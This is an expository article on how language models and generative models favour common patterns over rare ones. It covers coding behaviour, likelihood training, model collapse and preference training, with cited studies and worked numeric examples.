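A model could fail such a test because it keeps using the usual meaning or because it handles anything unfamiliar badly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes. They gave models the complete rules of a small programming language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. Another replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which are unfamiliar but have no usual meaning in a program.

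| Programs | Model | Usual rules | Familiar symbols swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (typically 19 lines) | QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Long (typically 794 lines) | QwQ 32B | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 39% | 47% |

On short programs, QwQ handled new symbols well but almost always failed when old symbols had new meanings, which is a clear case of excess pull. But the result depends on how the rules are written. When the same rules were written in a different notation, QwQ got 71% with swapped symbols. Gemini made almost no extra mistakes on short programs.

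On long programs, Gemini lost 30 points with swapped symbols and 22 with unfamiliar ones. Most of its loss therefore seems to come from the difficulty of applying any new rules over hundreds of lines, not from habit. Habit could account for somewhat more than the eight-point difference, because the unfamiliar symbols take up more tokens, which makes that version harder to read.

Open models trained for coding still have this problem. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tests whether they can predict if a program will run or stop with an error, and their accuracy drops sharply when the language's rules change. Even the names in a program can mislead a model. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), models sometimes reached different conclusions about a program after researchers renamed parts of it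 without changing what it did. A function called `sort` usually sorts, so its name is reasonable evidence of what it does, but the code is better evidence.

### Outdated library calls

Most programs rely on *libraries*, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. When the maintainers replace a function, they often label the old one *deprecated*, meaning it still works but programmers should stop using it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of calls to deprecated functions, so models' training data contains plenty of outdated code. It also cites a test in which 37.4% of the library functions GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated.

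If the replacement for a function appeared after a model's training ended, the model uses the old function because it doesn't know the new one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites research that identified the age of the training data as the main cause. But some models use old functions even when they can use the new ones. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) includes tasks that a program can solve with either a current or a deprecated function. When the task was to update existing code, the system most reliable at using current functions produced working programs 80.5% of the time, but only 50.0% if deprecated calls counted as errors. Nearly four in ten of its working programs therefore relied on a deprecated call. Running these programs wouldn't reveal the problem until the maintainers removed the old function.

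A company may have good reasons to keep an old version of a library, so the newest function isn't always the right one. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore runs models' programs under both old and new versions. It also cites evidence that models do better when they get the documentation for the right version. But *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed to produce a working call to a standard mathematical function even though it could search the internet.

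### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Some programming languages exist mostly as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub has about 340 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any of five puzzle or joke languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

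A few of the errors look like a pull toward ordinary code, such as the visible characters that often appeared in the models' Whitespace programs. But most of the Brainfuck errors seem to reflect a lack of skill, since miscounting the position in memory doesn't make a program more like Python.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, which tested *coding agents*, models that can edit files, run programs and revise their work. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the problems in Brainfuck, compared with 2.5% when it had to answer in one go. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80%, but the weaker Kimi K2.5 solved only 5%.

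The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves, then ran the result and corrected the Python. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. The agents still worked much better in Python, but they could use it to produce correct Brainfuck.

### Popular defaults

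When a request doesn't name a language, models usually pick Python. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found it in 90% to 97% of solutions to standard programming problems. Python is a sensible default for short exercises, but the models also used it more often than any other language in 23 of 40 cases where the project needed a faster one, such as C++ or Rust. The project descriptions gave a reason to choose another language, so some of this is probably excess pull, at least in the older models the study tested.

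Current agents have equally strong defaults but drop them when the existing code does otherwise. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) had four agents from Anthropic and OpenAI extend existing programs, which involved six routine choices, such as whether to store identifiers as integers. With no relevant code to follow, the agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code did the opposite, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs.

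The first result is nearly complete mode collapse, which researchers also measure by how much a model's solutions to one programming problem vary. The second shows almost no pull toward the usual choice. A model's default is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat someone's unusual code. However, all six existing examples in each program followed the unusual convention. A single exception is harder to preserve because the code around it supports the ordinary version.

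### Was the unusual line a mistake?

Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, although it wasn't one, to be compatible with an older spreadsheet program that did so. A line of code that does the same looks like a bug, and a model should correct it in a calendar app. But in a program that converts Excel's dates, the correction could make nearly every date wrong by a day. The line is identical in both programs, so a model has to check what the program is for before changing it.

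Models can also follow the code they are given too closely. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed an operator in unfinished programs, for example from a plus to a minus, and had models complete them. One such change cut the success rate of CodeGen, a small model, by more than half. A stronger pull toward ordinary code might have helped it.

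Ordinary code can be wrong, because programmers often make the same mistakes. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 16,899 one-line mistakes in Java code that someone had later fixed. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, the code that came before each mistake. Codex reproduced the mistake 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. In the remaining cases it wrote something else, which was usually wrong too.

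This shows that a model can repeat human mistakes that other programmers have already corrected. The test included only places where a person had already made a mistake, so Codex may not write twice as many bugs as correct lines in general. Codex also gave the bugs and the fixes about the same probability, so the result doesn't show that the bugs were more typical.

Codex produced fewer bugs relative to fixes when comments explained the code's purpose. When Jesse and colleagues added comments describing the correct code, it produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. Those comments reveal part of the answer, but even comments based on the faulty code reduced the ratio of bugs to fixes from about 2 to 1.6.

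### Special cases that disappear in a rewrite

*Refactoring* means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Suppose a shop's program contains the line `if customer == 4417: fee = 0`, because the shop once promised that customer free delivery. If a model drops the line while refactoring, the program is tidier, but it charges the customer for delivery and breaks the shop's promise.

There is little direct evidence on how often models turn unusual code into ordinary code. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) ran programs before and after refactoring on many automatically generated inputs and compared the results. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the refactorings changed what the program did, but this includes every kind of error, not just lost special cases. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that agents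 asked to fix a problem often add unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, and that these changes tend to follow patterns from the training data.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, in a case study where an agent moved an old business system to new code. The agent kept the rules that were written as explicit checks in the old code, but it lost several less obvious ones. One was an option that removed energy from a list of consumption types. Another stopped users from deleting certain codes, some of which the old program loaded from a database when it started.

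Without these rules, the new program behaves more like a typical program of its kind. But the rules were hard to find as well as unusual, so the agent may simply have missed them. A better test would use programs in which common and unusual rules are equally easy to find, and count how many of each remain after a rewrite.

### Do tests catch the loss?

Current agents can complete programming jobs that would take a professional a day. They can read the rest of the project and run its tests as they work, which gives them many chances to correct a guess based on more common code. But tests reveal a lost special case only if they cover it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 changes that agents had proposed to real projects. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python.

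Agents can write more tests, but these may mainly cover ordinary inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for complex Java functions. When an input could be true or false, the tests covered those values more than 93% of the time. They covered empty inputs 38.8% of the time, missing values 34.8% and negative numbers 23.8%. Code for handling errors scored 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues note that tests written by people have the same bias, so the models may have learned it from those tests.

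Other comparisons favour the models. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 0.62 kinds of unusual input per test file in agents' contributions and 0.32 in people's. But it counted only values written directly into a function call, so it missed cases where a programmer first stored an empty list in a variable. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model's tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs and existing human tests caught 17.2%, though the model was given relevant context from the project and the human tests were general-purpose. Models do neglect unusual inputs, but there is no good evidence that they do so more than programmers.

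Changing a single character can create a special case, and models may miss it. According to *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), the tests that models write depend more on how much of the code's text has changed than on whether its behaviour has changed. Testing with random inputs isn't reliable either, because they will rarely include a special case such as the one customer who gets free delivery. Programmers can help protect the line that creates a special case by adding a comment that explains it and a test that fails if the line disappears.

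## Does learning to predict likely data erase rare cases?

The language models in the previous sections all started with likelihood training. A model that ignored rare cases would score very badly in this training, even though such cases make up little of the data, because the penalty for giving zero probability to an example that occurs is unlimited.

### What the training objective rewards

Likelihood training minimises a quantity called *cross-entropy*. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to that token. If the possible tokens have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average loss is

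cross-entropy = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

Suppose that after the same opening words, 99% of writers use a common word and 1% use a rare one. If the model gives the rare word probability q, its average loss is −0.01 log q − 0.99 log(1 − q). This is lowest where 0.01/q = 0.99/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.01, the rare word's true share.

| Probability given to the rare word | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
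|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 0.5% | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 1% (the truth) | 0.056 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.059 | 0.003 |

The same is true for any number of options. The excess in the last column is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Cross-entropy doesn't reward a model for exaggerating the common word's share, so the objective doesn't make narrowing inevitable. But the table shows that the penalty for underestimating the rare word can be small. A model that gives it only a tenth of its true probability has an excess loss of just 0.014.

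### Why rare groups come last

Real models have limited data and parameters, so they never reach the minimum. The average loss weights each group by its share of the data, so a group with a share of e contributes only e times its own error.

Suppose 1% of people belong to a group in which 90% answer yes to some question, while only 10% of everyone else does. The training text shows who belongs to the group, so a model could learn the difference. If it doesn't, its best prediction is a 10.8% chance of yes for everyone. That matches the overall rate but is about 79 points too low for members of the group. This whole gap is excess pull, because the training text contained the information needed to avoid it.

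This mistake raises the average loss by only 0.017, from 0.325 to 0.342. For a group a tenth as large, it would add about 0.002, and a tiny improvement on everyone else's answers would reduce the loss by more than that. A model with limited capacity will therefore probably learn about the small group late or not at all. More capacity and more examples should help, because the model will eventually run out of easier improvements.

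### Where the missing probability goes

To measure how well models estimate the probabilities of rare sentences, researchers need the true probabilities, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore used an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million of those generated sentences and had them estimate the probabilities of 500,000 others.

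The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Part of this is unavoidable because, for sentences drawn from the true distribution, the average shortfall in log probability equals the KL divergence, which is positive for every imperfect model. Rarer sentences also tend to be longer, so small errors on each token add up.

The missing probability went to nonsense sentences. LeBrun and colleagues found that the models gave too much probability to sentences the researchers had scrambled by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They found no sign that the models overestimated common sentences, so this isn't a pull toward the average.

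Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off. The models were tiny by current standards, so today's models may not show the same plateau.

### Pictures that fall between the examples

Image models can favor values that fall between those in their training data. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained models on pictures of circles that were either 30% or 40% red. The models most often produced circles that were about 35% red, although the training data contained none. Models trained only on pictures with two or four objects often generated pictures with three.

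One reason is that the models were imprecise. Even when every training picture had exactly six dots, the models drew between four and nine. Blurring two nearby values this way makes them overlap in the middle. But the circles clustered around 35% more tightly than blurring alone would predict, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't explain why. When the two values were 30% and 90%, the results stayed separate. A model may therefore merge an unusual case with its near neighbours while preserving one that is very different.

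The effect isn't specific to likelihood training. It also appeared in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Lack of data isn't a good explanation either, because the models had at least 100,000 examples.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on pictures in which one shape appeared in only a quarter of the available colours. With 16 combinations of shape and colour, the models mostly respected this restriction. With 81, they still drew the shape about as often as they should have, but they used all the colours almost equally, so the restriction that made the shape unusual disappeared.

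*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) found the opposite problem in a simpler setting. In its main example, every handwritten "1" in the training data was green and every other digit was red. A GAN then drew 87% of its ones in green, compared with 35% after training on data in which half the images of each digit were green. It drew only about 1% of the other digits in green, so the study describes it as memorising the colour instead of learning it. Diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, did the same in every test with digits.

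This can matter, though it seems odd to call it a failure when a model that matched its training data perfectly would never draw a green 7. The study gives the example of Brugada syndrome, a rare heart disorder that is most common among people in their thirties and forties but also occurs in children. A model that had seen the disorder only in adults might generate adult heart recordings that show it but never a child's.

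*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion models learn coarse structure first, then finer features that depend increasingly on individual training examples. If the training data contains only a few examples of a rare feature, a model might copy them.

### Can a model be too varied?

If limited data is the cause, more of the right data should fix the problem. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this for the variety of a model's answers. They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which they call a collision:

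C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

For three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, C is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The *collision ratio* R is the model's C divided by the true C. The model repeats itself too much if R is above 1, as in mode collapse, and is too varied if R is below 1.

Skobelev and colleagues then imagine training many copies of a model on different samples of the same data. The average ratio splits into three parts:

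average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / true C

*Variance* measures how much the copies differ from each other. Suppose two answers are equally common, and one copy estimates 60% and 40% while another estimates 40% and 60%. Their estimates average to the correct 50%, but each copy has a C of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random errors can therefore make every copy too repetitive, even if they don't favour common answers on average.

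*Squared bias* is the sum of the squares of the errors that remain after averaging the copies. *Alignment* is twice the sum, over all answers, of each answer's true probability times its average error. It is positive when the errors add probability to common answers and negative when they remove it. Since the other two parts can't be negative, only alignment can make models too varied on average.

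An untrained model might give each of the three answers above a probability of one third. If all the copies do this, the variance is 0, the squared bias is 0.127 and the alignment is −0.253. These add up to −0.127, so C falls from 0.46 to 0.33 and R is 0.72.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

|model's C − true C| ≤ √(KL divergence)

If the model's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, C can be off by at most 0.1, and this maximum error shrinks to zero as the loss approaches the minimum. This limit on the error is less useful for long answers because the excess loss adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total excess of 1, so the formula allows C to be off by 1, which is the largest possible error.

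### What fine-tuning did to surveys and programs

In their first experiment, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random settings were too varied when trained on the least data, but most were too repetitive when trained on more. In the second language, the models began with a preference for 32 common tokens, but variance and squared bias still accounted for most of the excess repetition.

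The second experiment used 473 questions from the General Social Survey, an American election survey and the World Values Survey. Four small models answered as members of demographic groups, defined by traits such as age, sex and education. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often a model's answers for a group would match each other, and compared this with how often two real members of the group agreed. They then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers.

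In the third experiment, the models solved programming problems. Two long programs are almost never identical, so Skobelev and colleagues compared the programs' structure and used the average similarity as C. The target was the variety of correct solutions written by people. The table gives each model's median collision ratio before and after fine-tuning on all the available data.

| Model | General Social Survey: before | After | Programs: before | After | Valid Python before fine-tuning |
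|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% |

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave survey answers that were much too repetitive. With more than about 3,000 training answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 in all three surveys. With less data, fine-tuning could move the ratio further from 1. The smaller Qwen model started with almost exactly the right variety on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning.

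The two Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied. But most of their output wasn't valid Python, and the comparison left out the invalid output. The models also ran with different default settings. The result is therefore weak evidence that a competent model would do the same.

The survey results are stronger, but Skobelev and colleagues tested predictions about groups rather than individuals. That difference explains why their results seem to conflict with those for digital twins, where fine-tuning widened the spread of answers but assigned them to the wrong people. In the surveys, fine-tuning brought the models' probabilities close to each group's real answers. Before fine-tuning, 32% to 76% of a model's answers would typically have had to change to match the group's distribution, and afterwards only 6% to 11%. However, the models had trained on other people's answers to the same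 questions, so the experiment doesn't show that they could predict a group's answers to a new question.

### What a good collision ratio can hide

The collision ratio is also a poor guide to rare answers because squaring makes small probabilities much smaller. An answer with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to C.

Suppose two answers have a probability of 45% each, and 100 rare answers share the remaining 10% equally. The true C is 0.4051. If a model gets the two common answers right but replaces all 100 rare ones with a single answer that has a probability of 10%, its C is 0.415 and its ratio is 1.02. That ratio is well within the range that looks good in the surveys, even though the model no longer produces the answers that one person in ten gives.

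KL divergence is better in one respect, because it becomes infinite if a model gives a real answer no probability at all. But if an answer's true probability is 0.001 and the model gives it 0.0001, the excess loss is only about 0.0014. Researchers who care about rare cases therefore have to measure them separately, for example by collecting answers that 1% of people give and checking whether the model gives each one about 1% of the time.

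### How sampling settings cut off the tail

Sampling settings can remove rare answers even when a model's probabilities are perfect. Temperature, usually written T, raises each probability to the power of 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum of 0.46 gives 78%, 20% and 2%.

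*Top-p sampling* keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90%, and discards the rest. Here, the first two tokens reach 90%, so the third can never appear.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Only the top 90% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
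| Always the most probable | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The effect grows with the length of the text. If a sentence in an unusual style requires three choices that each have a probability of 10%, sampling from the model's own probabilities would produce it about once in 1,000 attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, it would appear about once in 97,000.

Developers have good reason to cut off the tail, which contains nonsense as well as rare but sensible continuations. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied how the two are mixed in 14 language models. They forced a model to continue with each of many possible tokens, let it finish the text, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Usable and unusable tokens were mixed together far down the list of tokens ranked by probability. This fits with LeBrun and colleagues' finding that models underestimate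 the probability of rare sentences and overestimate that of nonsense, which would lead them to rank some nonsense too high.

No cutoff can then separate usable continuations from unusable ones. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues required 80% of the kept tokens to be usable, the cutoff removed most of the usable continuations, and larger models weren't reliably better. These losses multiply with each step, so a cutoff that removes a fifth of the usable continuations at each of ten steps leaves only about 11% of the usable texts possible.

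Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because much of the added probability goes to nonsense. In one test, the researchers allowed only tokens they had judged usable for the first two steps. The output was more varied than with any standard cutoff, so the models contained sensible alternatives that the usual settings rarely reached.

The top-ranked answers aren't necessarily ordinary. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile", which few people would name first. Training on human preferences can also concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers before any of these settings apply.

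### When models train on the output of other models

Some of the text models generate ends up on the internet, where developers collect training data for the next models. If the generated text contains too few rare cases, the next model has fewer to learn from. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the result *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In its early stage, a model loses the tail of the original distribution. Later, the model's output may have little variety and hardly resemble the original data.

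Rare cases can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly and samples at random. If a case has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each model trains on 1,000 examples from the previous one, the first set of examples has a 37% chance of not including the case. The next model would then give it zero probability, and it could never come back. The examples might instead include the case twice, which would double its share. These gains and losses balance on average, so the expected share stays the same, but a rare case is always close to zero and will usually reach it before long. If the process continues indefinitely with no new data, only one case will remain, and the chance that it is this one is 1 in 1,000.

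Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. Each model generated continuations for the whole training set, and the next model trained on those instead of the originals. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, as well as some that it would never have generated. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

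The models wrote their continuations by beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing one at random. The experiment therefore combines the effects of repeated training on model output and of favoring probable text. It shows that the combination can be harmful, but not how much of the harm comes from the training.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions. In many experiments, researchers throw away all earlier data after each round, whereas developers usually keep it and add to it. When data accumulate this way, models tend not to get worse without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, so two groups can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. They still consider the threat to rare cases real, and point out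 that a model's average error can stay stable while its errors on those cases grow.

Later work mostly supports this more moderate view. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep and how the amount of training data changes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, but also cites a proof that keeping enough real data is critical for stability.

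Filtering the generated data can help or hurt. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider organisations such as hospitals that can't share their records. If a hospital keeps only the generated records that resemble those of its own patients, it discards cases that are rare or absent there but occur elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues show that this filtering speeds up model collapse. Comparing the generated records with a reference built from several hospitals' data reduced the loss of variety, and the hospitals didn't have to share their records.

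Counting how often a rare category appears may not reveal damage to it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained small image models on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories, after adding noise to some of the generated ones. Bags were the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had made some other items look enough like bags to be counted as bags, and had made many actual bags less recognisable.

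## What does training on human preferences and rewards add?

Likelihood training penalises a model for assigning low probability to anything people wrote. Most of the training that follows scores one reply at a time, without accounting for how often the model gives it. A model can therefore get a perfect score by repeating one good answer, even when many others are just as good.

### From ratings to a reward with a penalty

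Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which is more likelihood training, this time on example conversations with good replies. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual formula is

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

where exp(x) means 2.718… to the power of x. A reply wins half of the comparisons if the rewards are equal and 73% if its reward is one point higher.

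In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from where it started, which helps to keep its text coherent. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL(model ‖ base)

The KL divergence here measures how far the model is from the base model, although in practice the starting point is often the fine-tuned model. The larger b is, the closer the model stays to the base model and the less it shifts toward high-reward outputs.

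Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### How a taste for familiar text sharpens the probabilities

The model that maximises this quantity gives each reply

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / b)

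where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. This holds because the quantity equals a constant minus b times the KL divergence between the model and this distribution. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the best a model can do is to match the distribution exactly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add typicality bias to this formula. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is a reply's real quality plus a bonus for being typical, and they use the base model's own probability to measure how typical it is:

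reward = quality + a × log(base probability)

Since exp((a/b) × log p) is the same as p to the power of a/b, putting this reward into the formula gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + a/b) × exp(quality / b)

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their base probabilities to the power of 1 + a/b, which is 3 when a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

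| | Common answer | Less common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cubed | 0.216 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| After training | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% |

The effect is the same as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it is now built into the model's own probabilities.

A fairly small advantage in quality can cancel typicality bias. In this example, the rare answer would keep its original ratio to the common one if its quality were 0.36 points higher. By the comparison formula, raters without the bias would then prefer it 59% of the time. Typicality bias therefore matters most for stories, opinions and other requests where many answers are about equally good.

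### How strong is the bias?

To estimate *a*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each reply's probability under two large base models. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. The estimate of *a* was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

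The bias is probably real, but these numbers may overstate it. Two replies can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The analysis would then count a preference for clarity as typicality bias.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because it uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. If the rewards are on the same scale, the power would be 1.06 with b = 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, but 6.7 with b = 0.001. So the estimate supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in any particular model.

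*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a weaker check, in which five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability more than half the time in four collections of comparisons. But the replies in this check weren't matched for correctness, so the preferred ones may have been more probable because they were better. In one collection, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

### Collapse without any typicality bias

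A model can collapse even if raters don't prefer familiar text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the formula turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. Suppose two answers are equally probable in the base model, and one has a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9. Raters would prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time. But if b is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, the best possible model makes the better answer exp(100) times as probable as the other, a number with 44 digits.

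The penalty can also be reversed to KL(base ‖ model), which becomes infinite if the model completely drops an answer that the base model gives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that supervised fine-tuning minimises a divergence in this direction, which tends to spread probability over everything in the data. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same divergence doesn't have this benefit when it is only a penalty on a reward. The table applies their formulas to the two answers above.

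| b | Share of the slightly worse answer with the usual penalty | Share with the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 0.5% |

The reversed penalty keeps the worse answer alive, but only just. The strength of the penalty matters much more than its direction.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. If two correct answers both get a reward of 1, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model, whatever the value of b. A correct solution that was one-fifteenth as probable as another stays that way. Training on checkable answers therefore doesn't make a rare correct solution more probable relative to a common correct one.

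Actual training can reduce variety more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model favoured. The formula predicts the same mix as the base model in every run, so it doesn't explain why some runs settled on 2, and chance must have played a part. Once a model produces one answer more often, that answer also gets rewarded more often, and there may be little to push the model back.

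*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as only opposing that goal. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good but improbable answers by just enough to make all good answers equally probable. With this change, many runs of the experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

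Making all good answers equally probable suits a search for new drugs, which is one of their tests, but it would be wrong for predicting people. If 60% of a group hold one opinion and 1% hold another, a model that gives both equally often produces very varied answers but badly misrepresents the group.

### Asked for a 70/30 mix, GPT-4o gave one answer

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested directly whether models can produce a requested mix of answers. They told GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The percentages evidently affected GPT-4o's answers, but it responded as if asked which answer was more likely.

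Raising the temperature couldn't have restored the 70/30 mix. GPT-4o gave A more than a million times the probability of B, so the temperature would have had to be about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues also compared three small open models with their base models on five such targets. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match each target.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
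|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 54% |

The base models weren't reliable either, but post-training made all three worse on average, although Llama improved on one target, a 70/30 mix. The comparison may have favoured the base models, because their prompts included three worked examples and the post-trained models' prompts had none. But in another test, the researchers kept the prompt the same and added different fractions of the change that post-training had made to a model's parameters. The error generally grew as they added more of the change, in both model families they tried.

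Results vary among newer models. On the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave the more likely answer 77% of the time, which is close. But when it should have chosen evenly among five numbers, it gave one of them 46% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time in each test.

### Which stage does the damage?

OLMo-2 is useful here because its developers released the model after every stage of training. Jang and colleagues found that the error rose at each stage.

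| OLMo-2 7B | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32.1% |
| After DPO | 41.1% |
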